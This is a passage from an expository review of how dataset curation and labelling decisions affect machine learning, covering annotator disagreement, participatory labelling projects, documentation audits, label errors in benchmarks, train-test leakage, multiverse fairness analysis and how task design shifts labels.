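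Sometimes a team needs a single label even when annotators disagree. Three of the ten interviewees believed that some of their items were truly ambiguous but still needed one answer for the next stage of work. For example, a clinic has to decide whether to refer a patient, and a moderator has to decide whether to remove a post. The team can choose the answer by a stated rule, such as a majority vote or the more cautious option, and keep the individual votes in a separate column. A single label is also right when the question has a factual answer, such as a reliable biopsy result, which should stand however many annotators disagree with it.

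A vote on whether a comment is insulting depends partly on who is voting. Munir and colleagues describe a study in which changing the make-up of a "jury" of annotators changed 14% of decisions about toxic comments. This is a serious effect for a system that moderates millions of posts. The other 86% of decisions stayed the same, so a team could save its longer discussions for the comments whose decisions change.

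### Annotators who can change the categories

Some recent projects revise their list of categories when labellers raise doubts. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which activists, journalists and researchers labelled news reports of feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries took part. The organisers drafted a list of good and bad reporting practices and asked participants to revise it.

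Participants' additions included the use of passive verbs to excuse a killer, which is common in Spanish-language news. They also found faults that would have stayed hidden in a client's email. The English draft gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language. In Spanish this became "crimen pasional", a phrase that people have long used to excuse such murders. Participants couldn't agree on whether a report should give the exact location of a crime, because countries document crimes differently. The organisers then held separate workshops in Spanish and English and grouped people by region. Gao and colleagues call the goal a "tactical consensus", an agreement that lets people label together without pretending their contexts are the same. Two participants later asked to study the disagreements that remained in the dataset.

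*Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) followed Tattle, an organisation in India that builds datasets on online abuse with people who have experienced it or work with victims. Contributors to a list of slurs pointed out that some sexual insults also demean sex work as a job, and suggested "profession" as a new category. Contributors to a Hindi safety test for language models argued that one of its original topics, "sex-related crimes", should be changed to sexual violence, which has a different scope.

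Tattle paid the 23 contributors to the safety test 1,200 rupees an hour (about $13.50), roughly ten times the usual Indian rate, and later shared out the money left in the budget. Even if all 23 had attended all six workshops, their pay would have totalled only about $4,200 for a planned 2,000 prompts, excluding staff time and counselling. Tattle nevertheless learned that its funder considered the approach expensive and was unlikely to pay for a larger version.

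Contributors could change categories, but this did not make them want to run the project. Most thought Tattle should make the decisions about licensing the data to technology companies, and some had more urgent worries than online abuse, including physical violence. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues treat shared control of the datasets as an unsolved problem.

Participation also creates work that the finished dataset would not show. Hall, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *The Human Labour of Data Work*, look back on building a dataset of dishes from around the world. They found that it depended on "community ambassadors" who won people's trust, made it possible for them to take part and explained what local customs meant.

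The people who ran the feminicide and food projects also wrote the accounts of them, and Chandhiramowuli helped Tattle define the topics of its safety test. These accounts are good evidence that annotators notice things a project's designers miss, but they don't compare the resulting labels with those of an ordinary labelling company, or test whether a model trained on those labels works better.

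### What observers see and what they miss

Watching people work reveals things they wouldn't think to mention. In an interview without the picture, Ali would have said that judging age was easy, and the researcher would not have learned that he relied on faint lines around someone's eyes. The Norwegian managers could describe what they wanted from their system, but the researchers had to follow a janitor to see how his own spreadsheet worked and why he preferred it.

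Observers also affect the work they watch, and they can study only the workplaces that let them in. Both labelling companies required Miceli and her colleagues to sign non-disclosure agreements, which stopped them from saying much about the clients.

That secrecy is one reason field studies rarely connect a decision to a later failure. Another is that the people doing the work often don't know what it is for. On a project about damaged cars, Ali had no idea why the client wanted the pictures, and Eva could only guess that the client was building an app for insurers. Most fieldwork also ends within weeks or months, but the cascades that Sambasivan and colleagues traced to the physical world took up to two or three years to appear. And an observer sees hundreds of small decisions without knowing which will matter.

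As a result, different researchers have studied the two ends of the process. Miceli and colleagues watched people label faces but did not see what the finished model did with them. Lebovitz and colleagues studied a hospital that was disappointed by five tools, long after other people had made the labels. To connect the two ends, a researcher would need the annotators' original votes, the client's corrections and the model's mistakes on the same kinds of images. A hospital that helps to develop its own tools would be a good place for such a study. Urbanside's mammography tool came from a research group affiliated with the hospital, so the doctors who found the tool inadequate may have been able to contact the people who knew how the labels were made.

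## Audits of datasets and their documentation

Fieldwork takes weeks at a single workplace, but an audit can cover a hundred datasets because it needs only what their creators have published. The auditors choose a sample of datasets and write a checklist. One or more coders then read each dataset's documentation and mark which items they can find. The result is usually a percentage, such as the share of datasets whose documentation explains how annotators labelled the data.

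A tick on such a list means that somebody recorded a decision, whether or not the decision was sound. Suppose the invented eye-disease team had written on its dataset page that it removed dust from the photographs before grading. A coder would tick the box for cleaning, even though the data would be unfit for a dusty clinic. A second team that kept the dust for good reasons but wrote nothing about it would get no tick.

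Other audits examine the data themselves, for example by looking for wrong labels. They can find undocumented faults, but they need a separate way to decide what is correct.

### What the documentation leaves out

In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked the documentation of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four public repositories: Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the collection at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). They first published this work in 2023. They drew most of their questions from datasheets and worded them all as yes-or-no questions. They read only the page where users download the data, so a detail that appeared only in an accompanying paper counted as missing.

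| Information on the download page | All 100 | Hugging Face | Kaggle | OpenML | UCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the dataset has already served | 95% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Licence and terms of use | 79% | 48% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Missing values | 50% | 0% | 12% | 100% | 88% |
| Recommended split into training and test data | 31% | 92% | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| How the creators sampled, cleaned or labelled the data | 39% | 32% | 24% | 56% | 44% |
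| Who did that work, and their pay | 11% | 44% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Other ways of sampling, cleaning or labelling | 2% | 0% | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| Known errors (an erratum) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Someone choosing a dataset could nearly always find out how other people had used it. Sixty-one of the 100 pages had no explanation of how the creators had sampled, cleaned or labelled the data. Only two pages listed uses the dataset was not suitable for. Of the 38 datasets about people, two had information on whether those people had consented.

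The missing errata could mean that nobody had found an error in any of the 100 datasets, or that people had found errors and recorded them somewhere else. The second explanation is more likely for at least some of the datasets, because other researchers have found many wrong labels in famous datasets.

Popular datasets also tend to be old, and many were created when few people expected this kind of documentation. Rondina and colleagues acknowledge this bias but point out that the creators could have updated their pages. None of the 50 datasets from OpenML and UCI had been updated since the start of 2021.

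Research papers have similar gaps. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2019) examined papers that trained classifiers for Twitter posts. The sample consisted of random batches from 494 papers on a preprint server, plus 29 from a database of peer-reviewed work. For each paper that used new human labels, the researchers recorded whether it reported who the annotators were, what instructions they had, whether several people had labelled the same items, how well they agreed and what crowdworkers earned. Reporting varied widely, and for some questions "no information" was one of the most common answers. The study also cites an earlier finding that, depending on the venue, between 33% and 81% of papers on language technology did not name the language they studied, which was usually English.

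Geiger and colleagues treated their own audit as a labelling project. Each week, five students read the same papers independently, then met to discuss disagreements until they reached a consensus. They could judge only what the papers reported, so a team that trained its annotators well but did not report it would look the same as a team that gave them no training.

Earlier research on computer vision datasets suggests that some of these omissions reflect what dataset creators value. The creators tended to favour efficiency over care and model work over data work, and they would have had little reason to describe labelling if they saw it as a routine step. They also presented their data as universal instead of describing the context it came from.

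Documentation may also leave out a step because nobody took it. *TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the papers, datasheets and websites documenting 114 datasets that contain human voices. Its criteria were lenient. For example, a dataset passed on consent if its documentation addressed any one of nine questions. Even so, documentation for datasets scraped from the internet almost never mentioned consent or privacy. A team that downloads thousands of YouTube videos has probably not asked the speakers, so these omissions may accurately reflect what happened. Teams that recruited speakers directly or through crowdsourcing reported more, but the documentation for only just over half of the crowdsourced datasets said whether participants were paid.

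Hutiri and colleagues also distinguish a bare statement from one with evidence. If the documentation only says that taking part was voluntary, the answer is "yes". If it also includes the message that participants received, the answer is "yes with evidence", and a reader can judge whether people felt free to refuse.

### Why some boxes get filled in

The repositories in the table often differ by more than their users' carefulness could plausibly explain. Nearly all the Hugging Face pages included a recommended data split and none gave information on missing values, while OpenML had almost the opposite pattern. Rondina and colleagues attribute this to the forms that repositories provide. Information is usually present when the form has a field for it and almost always absent when it doesn't.

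A website's form can prompt an uploader to write something they would otherwise have forgotten, or the website can fill in the field itself by counting rows and empty cells. This kind of counting can find missing values, but it cannot determine why a team discarded 145 blurred photographs. All 11 datasets with details of who did the sampling, cleaning or labelling were on Hugging Face, where a standard "dataset card" offers tags for this purpose. A tag such as "crowdsourced" gives a user some idea of who the annotators were but does not include their instructions.

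The four repositories also hold different kinds of datasets, so the comparison does not prove that the forms caused the difference. A better test would compare the same dataset on two repositories, but Rondina and colleagues removed such duplicates from their sample.

More recent figures also suggest that it matters where a dataset is hosted. *Croissant Baker* (2026) examines the 497 papers accepted in 2025 by the datasets track at NeurIPS, the machine learning conference. Of these, 426 (85.7%) had a retrievable description of their dataset in Croissant, a machine-readable format. Among papers in the category "deep-learning scenarios", all 13 datasets on Hugging Face had a Croissant file, compared with 4 of the 12 hosted elsewhere. Among papers on evaluation, 19 of 20 datasets on Hugging Face had one, compared with 8 of 16 elsewhere. A Croissant file makes a dataset easier to find and load,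 but it does not show that anyone described the labelling.

Expectations at a conference or journal may also affect what dataset papers document. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compares 232 dataset papers from the NeurIPS track between 2021 and 2023 with papers in scientific data journals. About 54% of the NeurIPS papers explained how the dataset would be maintained, against 0.4% of the journal papers, and 65% discussed limits on how far the data generalise, against 8%. The NeurIPS track is for machine learning data, and authors there know that readers will train models on what they publish. Journal authors may never have expected this, so the gap does not necessarily mean they were careless.

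### How much depends on the checklist

In *VIDS*, Muthu and Shalen (2026) scored four widely used medical imaging datasets on 22 points. BraTS, a collection of brain scans, got 39%. The Medical Segmentation Decathlon, which covers ten tasks on different parts of the body, got 30%. LIDC-IDRI, a set of chest CT scans, got 27%, and CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, got 20%.

These scores need caution because the 22 points come from a standard that Muthu and Shalen themselves propose as an addition to existing formats. A dataset built to their standard scores 100% by design. Several points concern file layout, including a marker file that identifies the type of dataset. Muthu and Shalen also gave only half a point for information a computer could not read, so a dataset with a perfect written description and no structured files would get 50% on those points.

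The scores would still be low without the nine points on folder structure and image files, with BraTS at 35%, the Decathlon at 23%, LIDC-IDRI at 27% and CheXpert at 15%. The four datasets were weakest on provenance, where they averaged about 8%. Provenance here meant who had annotated each image, with what qualifications and tool, when, and with what review.

Muthu and Shalen then converted 100 of the LIDC-IDRI scans to their own format, and the new version passed all 21 automatic checks. The original project kept its radiologists anonymous, so the converted files list the annotator as "LIDC-IDRI Radiologist Panel", which is honest. The annotator field is now complete, but a user still cannot find out which radiologist outlined a particular nodule. The conversion also added a useful measure of how much the radiologists' outlines overlapped. Muthu and Shalen accept that a bad dataset in their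 format is still bad, but they argue that its faults become easier to see.

*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) audited 16 evaluation datasets. For each topic, two coders gave a dataset 0 if the topic was absent, 1 if the documentation mentioned it and 2 if a user could inspect it, for instance in a data field or a scoring rule. All 16 scored 2 for where their content came from, but only 1 for whom or what the results were meant to represent. A medical benchmark, for example, may fully document the exams its questions came from but give users no way to check whether a good score means anything for a clinic in another country. Nine of the 16 mentioned their annotators, but none provided details about them that a user could analyse.

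Eleven of the datasets had inspectable rules for handling different versions of a correct answer, but such rules can still mark correct answers wrong. Nayeem and Rafiei tested this on DROP, a reading comprehension test, by changing only the spelling, date format or time format of correct answers, for example from "color" to the British "colour". Under DROP's official exact-match rule, the share marked correct fell from 100% to 33.3%. Under a more forgiving rule that gives credit for matching words, the score fell to 77.2%.

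The size of the effect is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the exact-match drop is about 36 to 92 percentage points. Nayeem and Rafiei also chose answers that they could rewrite, so the experiment does not show how many points a real model loses on the whole test. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, similar changes left two of the three correctness measures unchanged.

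### Tracing a test back to its source

A more demanding audit compares the finished dataset with the study that produced it. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) does this for all 128 datasets in the UCR archive, the standard collection for testing programs that classify time series (sequences of measurements, such as a heartbeat trace).

Three of the datasets come from an experiment in which researchers recorded pigs before and during induced bleeding. They wanted to know whether signals such as airway pressure could reveal the bleeding before it became critical. The archive's curators relabelled the recordings by animal, so the task is now to identify which of 52 pigs a recording came from. Even a perfect score on this task would not show that a program can detect blood loss.

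Swelam and colleagues judged that 52 of the 128 tasks were artificial in some way. In some, the curators had turned a detail of the recording, such as the season in which people used electricity, into the label. In others, researchers had staged or simulated the data to demonstrate a method. Artificial tasks can still be a fair way to compare two algorithms, and the curators had said that many datasets did not reflect real applications. But it is a mistake to treat a high average across the archive as evidence that a program is ready for use in a hospital.

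The audit also found leakage, which occurs when the test data are not independent of the training data, in 41 datasets. In 17 of them, at least one test series was an exact copy of a training series. The other 24 had no exact copies, but their training and test sets shared people or other sources of data in a way that did not suit the task.

Leakage does not always change the score much. In a dataset called Crop, 2,753 of the 16,800 test series had copies in the training data. MiniRocket, a widely used classifier, got 99.2% of the copied series right and 72.2% of the rest. Its overall score was therefore about 77%, a little over four percentage points higher than its score without the copies. In PowerCons, a set of electricity records, 37% of the test series were copies, but the classifier also got 99.1% of the others right.

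Swelam and colleagues could not tell whether 65 datasets had leakage, because the necessary information was missing. They could confirm that the parts of the split were properly separated in only seven datasets. One of the 65 contains hand gestures from ten people, and nobody recorded whether all of a person's gestures went into the same part of the split. Without that record, a score of 80% could measure how well a program recognises gestures from new people or only from people in its training data.

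AI agents did much of the reading. One agent traced each dataset and quoted its sources, another checked the quotations, and two more worked out the verdicts again from the records. The human researchers settled cases where the agents disagreed or had low confidence. Using agents made it feasible to trace 128 datasets, and anyone can check the evidence in the published records. But the researchers did not have to review verdicts on which the agents confidently agreed, so a shared misreading could have survived. A script found the exact copies by comparing the numbers, so this doubt does not apply to them.

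### Wrong labels in famous test sets

The best-known audit of labels is by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They looked for errors in ten popular datasets of images, text and sound. The largest contained more than 50 million drawings, so they could not ask people to check everything. Instead they used a method called confident learning to choose what people should check:

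1. A model predicts the label of every item without having trained on that item, and gives a probability for each possible label.
2. The method uses these predictions to estimate how often each class gets mistaken for each other class, for example how many images labelled "tiger" really show a cheetah. This gives an estimate of the total number of errors.
3. It calculates a margin for each item, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label. If an image has the label "tiger" and the model gives 0.05 to tiger and 0.90 to cheetah, the margin is −0.85.
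4. It flags the items with the lowest margins, up to the estimated number of errors.
5. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, look at each flagged item separately. They say whether it shows the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. If fewer than three choose the given label, it counts as an error.

For two very large datasets, the workers checked only a random sample of the flagged items.

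On average, the workers confirmed only 51% of the flagged items as errors, but the method greatly reduced the number of items that people had to examine. The estimated error rate averaged 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.1% in QuickDraw, the set of drawings. In the validation set of ImageNet, a photograph collection that researchers have long used to compare vision models, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images, or 5.8%.

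Northcutt and colleagues also checked what the method had missed. Experts examined one unflagged image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, spending about 67 seconds on each label, compared with five seconds for the online workers. They found a problem with 16% of the images, which would bring the error rate for the whole set to about 20%. However, most of the problem images contained more than one of the listed objects, so the given label was incomplete rather than simply false. Only 3.2% of the unflagged images had a wrong label and a clear replacement.

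### Whether the errors changed the rankings

Northcutt and colleagues rescored 34 ready-made ImageNet models after correcting or removing the bad labels, and the ranking of the models was largely unchanged. Someone who had used ImageNet to choose between them would usually have made the same choice with the corrected labels.

The ranking of the 34 models changed greatly when Northcutt and colleagues scored them only on the 1,428 images that had a wrong label and an agreed replacement. NASNet, a large model, ranked first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at learning the annotators' systematic mistakes, which raises their scores on a test that contains the same mistakes.

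They then simulated noisier test sets by randomly removing correctly labelled images. Images with a wrong label and a clear correct alternative initially made up 2.9% of the set. When this share reached about 9%, ResNet-18 outperformed the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. Many datasets used in practice may well be that noisy, as the insurance decisions described in Sambasivan and colleagues' interviews seem to have been.

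However, the way these images were chosen weakens this part of the evidence. Northcutt and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to flag possible ImageNet errors, and a flagged image entered the group of 1,428 only if workers then agreed with the label the model suggested. This gives ResNet-50, and probably its smaller relative ResNet-18, an advantage on the corrected labels, where ResNet-50 rose to second place. The same pattern appears in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where a VGG model flagged the errors and a small VGG model then beat a larger one. The advice to prefer smaller models for noisy data may still be right, but some of the reversal could come from how the images were chosen. A fairer test would have people label a random sample without seeing any model's suggestion.

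The finding about the overall rankings is more reliable, and it suggests that flawed test labels do less damage than one might expect. A few per cent of wrong labels will often not make a team choose the worse of two models, especially if one is clearly better. Wrong labels matter more when the models perform similarly, or when a team needs to know a model's actual accuracy and not just which model is best.

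### Does missing documentation predict worse models?

None of these audits compared models trained on well-documented data with models trained on poorly documented data, so they cannot show whether a dataset with a low documentation score is likely to produce a worse system.

The UCR audit comes closest, but its figures can mislead. Excluding the eight synthetic datasets and the 65 unclear ones, 41 of the remaining 55 had leakage. That share cannot be assumed to hold for the unclear datasets, because a single copied series is enough to establish leakage, while proving that the data are properly separated usually requires good records. Datasets with poor records and no copies therefore end up in the unclear group, whether or not they have leakage.

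ImageNet is famous and has a long publication record, but it still contains label errors. Northcutt and colleagues noticed that datasets with more careful labelling and human checking generally had fewer errors than those that relied on automatic collection. Their observation concerns how people did the work, though, and a team can work carefully without documenting much.

Even a strong correlation between documentation quality and model performance would be difficult to interpret. A well-funded team can afford both better annotators and better documentation, so its model might do well for reasons unrelated to the documentation. To separate the effect of documentation from that of funding, researchers could collect many datasets for the same task, have coders score their documentation without knowing how any model performed, and train the same model on each. They would then test every model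 on new data from outside the datasets and compare only projects with similar budgets and amounts of data.

Poor records can also waste time and data without making a model less accurate. A robotics practitioner interviewed by Sambasivan and colleagues lost four months of medical data, and so had no model to score on those data. Someone who wants to reuse a dataset may have to spend weeks finding out what a column means, or give up and collect the data again. An audit that looked only at accuracy would miss these losses, which may be the most common result of leaving a decision unrecorded.

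## Experiments that change one data decision

Researchers can test the effect of a curation decision by changing only that decision in a dataset, training the model again and comparing the results. Everything else stays the same, including the type of model and the test, so a difference larger than chance would explain must come from the decision they changed. An engineer who blames a failed model on bad labels may be right, but lacks this comparison because they have never seen the same project with good labels.

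Two training runs on identical data can produce slightly different models, so researchers train on each version of the data several times. When people produce the data, researchers also have to assign them to versions at random, or one version might get the more careful annotators. If a team cleans the training and test data together, a higher score may come from a better model or an easier test.

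Changing one decision at a time doesn't show how decisions interact. Sorting people into age bands, for example, might be harmless with one type of model but not with another. A multiverse analysis runs every combination of plausible choices to see how much the result changes. Psychologists introduced the method in 2016, in response to doubts about whether findings in their field would replicate.

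### One prediction task, 61,440 ways

*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) applied multiverse analysis to fairness. The researchers used US census survey data to predict whether people under 65 with a yearly income below $30,000 had public health insurance, and they varied nine decisions.

| Decision | Options | What the options include |
|---|---|---|
| Personal attributes the model may use | 4 | Leave out race, sex, both or neither |
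| Racial groups in the training data | 5 | Keep all, drop the smallest, keep only the two largest |
| Scaling of numbers | 2 | Scale or leave alone |
| Age | 4 | Exact age, ten-year bands |
| Income | 4 | Exact income, $10,000 bands |
| Coding of ordered categories | 2 | One number or several yes-or-no columns |
| Type of model | 4 | Logistic regression, random forest |
| Stratification of the split | 4 | By insurance, by race, by both or not at all |
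| Cutoff for the final decision | 3 | A fixed score or a fixed share of people |

Multiplying the options gives 61,440 combinations, and the researchers computed a fairness score for each.

A purely random split can leave the training and test sets with slightly different mixes of people. Stratifying prevents this for a chosen column, for example by giving both sets the same share of insured people. The cutoff turns the model's score for each person into a yes or no. The usual rule is to predict insurance for anyone with a score of at least 0.5. An agency that can help only a tenth of people might instead treat the lowest-scoring 10% as uninsured.

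Simson and colleagues measured fairness between racial groups with the equalized odds difference, which uses two rates. The true positive rate is the share of insured people whom the model correctly predicts to be insured. The false positive rate is the share of uninsured people whom it wrongly predicts to be insured. For each rate, one finds the largest gap between any two groups, and the score is the larger of the two gaps:

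equalized odds difference = max(largest gap in true positive rate, largest gap in false positive rate)

If two groups have true positive rates of 0.80 and 0.65 and false positive rates of 0.30 and 0.10, the gaps are 0.15 and 0.20, so the score is the larger gap, 0.20. A score of 0 means that each rate is the same in every group, and 1 is the worst possible result.

Across the 61,440 combinations, the fairness score ranged from 0 to 1, and F1 ranged from 0 to 0.598, with most combinations close together. The correlation between the two was only 0.149, so a linear relationship accounts for about 2% of the variation (0.149² ≈ 0.02). A team that picked its model by F1 would learn almost nothing about how evenly it treats racial groups. Picking by fairness alone would be no better, because a model that never predicts insurance has both rates at 0 in every group, which gives it a perfect fairness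 score and an F1 of 0.

Simson and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in the fairness score each decision and combination of decisions explained. The way they stratified the split explained 37.5%, the cutoff alone explained 8.1%, and the interaction between the two explained another 31.3%. The interaction means that the cutoff's effect depended on how they stratified the split. The 10% cutoff produced the least fair models when they stratified the split by insurance, but the fairest models on average with every other kind of split.

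Each of the remaining effects explained less than 1%. These include the separate effects of putting ages or incomes into bands, scaling numbers and dropping racial groups from the training data, even though one option for dropping groups removed 27% of the training records. This is evidence against the idea that early cleaning choices matter most and later steps only pass on the damage. Splitting is a curation decision too, but it comes late and most teams treat it as routine.

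Every combination used the same survey and the same definition of public insurance, so the result does not show that early decisions, such as whom to survey or what to predict, have little effect. The shares also depend on the options the researchers listed, so a more drastic way of handling income might have given income a larger share.

### Whether tiny groups inflate the spread

Surprisingly, the split matters much more than the people the model learns from. This may be partly because of how the score is calculated. The main analysis compared nine racial categories and took the largest gap between any two. The smallest category made up about 0.01% of the data, which would be two people in a test set of 20,000.

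Suppose a model correctly identifies 60% of insured people in every group. If the smallest group has only one insured person in the test set, the measured rate for that group is either 0% or 100%. That is 60 or 40 points away from the other groups, so even this model can't score better than about 0.4. With two insured people in the group, the model still scores 0.4 or worse about half the time (0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52). With 100, the measured rate would usually fall within ten points of the true 60%.

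The cutoff can make the swings larger. If a team treats only the lowest-scoring 10% as uninsured, the true positive rate in the large groups might be 0.95. The gap is then 0.05 if the one insured person in the smallest group scores just above the cutoff, and 0.95 if that person scores just below it. Since the split determines who is in the test set, this swing would appear in the results as an effect of the split and an interaction between the split and the cutoff, which were the two largest effects in the study.

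Taking the largest gap among many groups can therefore inflate the spread, but it is hard to say by how much here. Simson and colleagues repeated the whole analysis five times with different random splits and found a similar spread and similar shares each time, which rules out one unlucky split as the explanation. Tiny groups could still explain the spread, because every new split would again leave only a handful of people in the smallest category. The shares could also stay the same even if a different option came out fairest each time, because a decision's share measures how far it moves the score.

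The researchers also scored the models after merging all the minority groups into one and comparing it with the white majority, and report that merging can consistently mask unequal treatment. Lower scores after merging would fit the small-numbers explanation, but they would also appear if the models treated one small group badly and averaging hid this. Recalculating the shares using only groups with at least 100 insured and 100 uninsured people in the test set could separate the two explanations. Until someone does this, the 37.5% is best read as a result about this score on these data, and as weak evidence that splitting matters more than cleaning elsewhere.

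### The same model, scored 28 ways

In a second analysis, Simson and colleagues changed only how they evaluated each model. They either merged the minority groups or kept them separate, and either kept or removed the groups that had been dropped from training. They also used seven versions of the test population, including the full population, only Los Angeles, only San Francisco and only US citizens, which gave 28 ways to evaluate each model.

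For 94.5% of the models, these choices alone moved the fairness score by at least 0.9. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another, with the same predictions. The researchers call the deliberate use of this freedom to choose an evaluation "fairness hacking".

Small numbers probably contribute as well, because a single county contains fewer people from every group, which makes extreme gaps more likely. If everyone left in the test belongs to one group, there is no gap to measure and the score is 0. This could happen with one of the seven options, which used the area with the largest share of white people. The 94.5% therefore means that a buyer can't tell much from the score alone, not that the models behaved erratically. The buyer also needs to know which groups the supplier compared and how many people were in each.

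A full multiverse analysis takes a lot of computation, but a small sample may be enough. When the researchers recalculated the shares from a random 1% of the combinations (about 600), the results had an average correlation of 0.996 with those from the full analysis, although the ranking of the minor decisions was less reliable. They advise against simply choosing the combination with the best score, and they make no general claim about which decisions matter most because they studied only one task.

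### The layout of a labelling task

Simson and colleagues took their labels as given. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layout of a labelling task changes the labels and the models trained on them. In late 2022, they recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and randomly assigned each to one of five layouts. Everyone read the same definitions and examples. Each group labelled the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, with three people in each group labelling each tweet.

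| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

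The share of hate speech labels varied by 6.7 percentage points between layouts, which is about 600 labels out of 9,000. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common layout in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. Annotators using it may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the two options side by side may have made them think too hard about the difference. In the two layouts where annotators went through all their tweets twice, each question got fewer positive answers when it came second, possibly because they were tired. The experiment was not designed to separate these explanations.

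The researchers then trained BERT, a language model often used to classify text, on the labels from each layout. They repeated the training ten times and tested the models on 750 other tweets with labels from all five layouts. Balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of positive and negative items that a model gets right, ranged from 0.772 to 0.802 for offensive language and from 0.681 to 0.704 for hate speech. No layout was clearly the best, and models did no better on labels from their own layout than on those from the others.

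Models whose accuracy differs by only two or three points can still disagree about particular tweets. Kern and colleagues compared the models' predictions using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels agreed less with the four models trained on other layouts (0.68 to 0.75) than those four did with one another (0.86 to 0.90). If a platform used one of these models, the layout could affect whose posts get flagged even if overall accuracy hardly changed.

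The choice of tweets made an effect easier to find, because the researchers deliberately included contested ones. Annotators in an earlier project had disagreed about nearly two thirds of the 3,000 tweets. The layout would probably change a smaller share of labels in an ordinary stream of mostly harmless posts.

### Asking about a feature or a rule

The wording of a question can have a larger effect than its layout. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented rules for four settings: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet policy for an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited anything with at least one of three features. The pet policy, for example, excluded dogs that were large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking.

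One group of participants looked at a photograph of a dog and answered yes or no for each feature, without seeing the policy. If a participant said yes to any feature, the researchers recorded a violation. Another group read the policy, decided whether the dog broke it and then marked which features justified the decision. Logically, the two methods should give the same result.

Each setting had 2,000 items, and 20 people labelled every item under each method. The study had 3,373 participants. In all four settings, more items counted as violations when people were asked about features. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The gap was often wider for items that people found hard to judge. Of the contested meals, 63% got significantly different results under the two methods.

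Arithmetic could explain some of this. If any one of three features creates a violation, a careless participant who wrongly says yes to 5% of features will reject about 14% of acceptable dogs (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14). But arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because people who were judging a rule also gave fewer yes answers on 11 of the 12 individual features. Context doesn't fully explain the gap either. A third group learned what the features were for, such as whether clothes suited an office or school, but did not see the rule, and their answers still differed from those of people judging violations.

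Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm somebody. That seems plausible, although the answers in the experiment had no real consequences, such as someone losing a home or a dog.

The researchers trained models on both sets of labels and tested them against the judgements of people who had seen the rule. Models trained on feature labels were less accurate and flagged more items that were acceptable. On average, using feature labels reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or removing 50–95% of the data. For comments, switching a small model to rule-based labels helped more (about 5.5%) than replacing it with a larger model (about 2%), though results in this setting varied a lot between runs.

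These comparisons treat the direct judgements as ground truth, which makes sense if the aim is to reproduce how people apply a rule. A landlord who wanted to exclude every large dog, with no benefit of the doubt, might prefer the feature labels, and the models' ranking could then reverse. The size of the gap may also differ outside the experiment, because the participants were online workers applying invented rules and the researchers had selected items in which at least one feature was arguably present.

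The finding is still a serious warning about reusing data. A team might use a dataset that records whether comments contain obscene language to decide which comments to delete. Even if the original labels were careful and consistent, the resulting filter could be harsher than the people it is meant to imitate.

### Automated cleaning and fairness

Organisations that retrain models every night can't inspect each new record by hand, so they often rely on automatic cleaning. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues tested common cleaning methods on five datasets about income, credit and heart disease. They filled in missing values with an average or a standard value, replaced outliers, and reversed labels that a program flagged as probably wrong. They trained and evaluated 26,400 models.

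They used two measures of fairness that can conflict. Equal opportunity requires the model to approve the same share of deserving people in each group. Predictive parity requires that the same share of approved people in each group be deserving. Suppose two groups of loan applicants each contain 100 people who would repay. In the first group, a model approves 80 of them and 20 people who would not repay. In the second, it approves 60 who would repay and 15 who would not. In both groups, 80% of those approved would repay, so the model satisfies predictive parity. But it approves 80% of the people who would repay in the first group and 60% in the second, so it fails equal opportunity.

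For missing values, the researchers compared cleaned and uncleaned versions in 108 configurations, with groups defined by a single attribute such as sex, race or age.

| Effect of cleaning missing values | Worse | No significant change | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 13.0% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Equal opportunity | 37.0% | 48.1% | 14.8% |
| Predictive parity | 22.2% | 47.2% | 30.6% |

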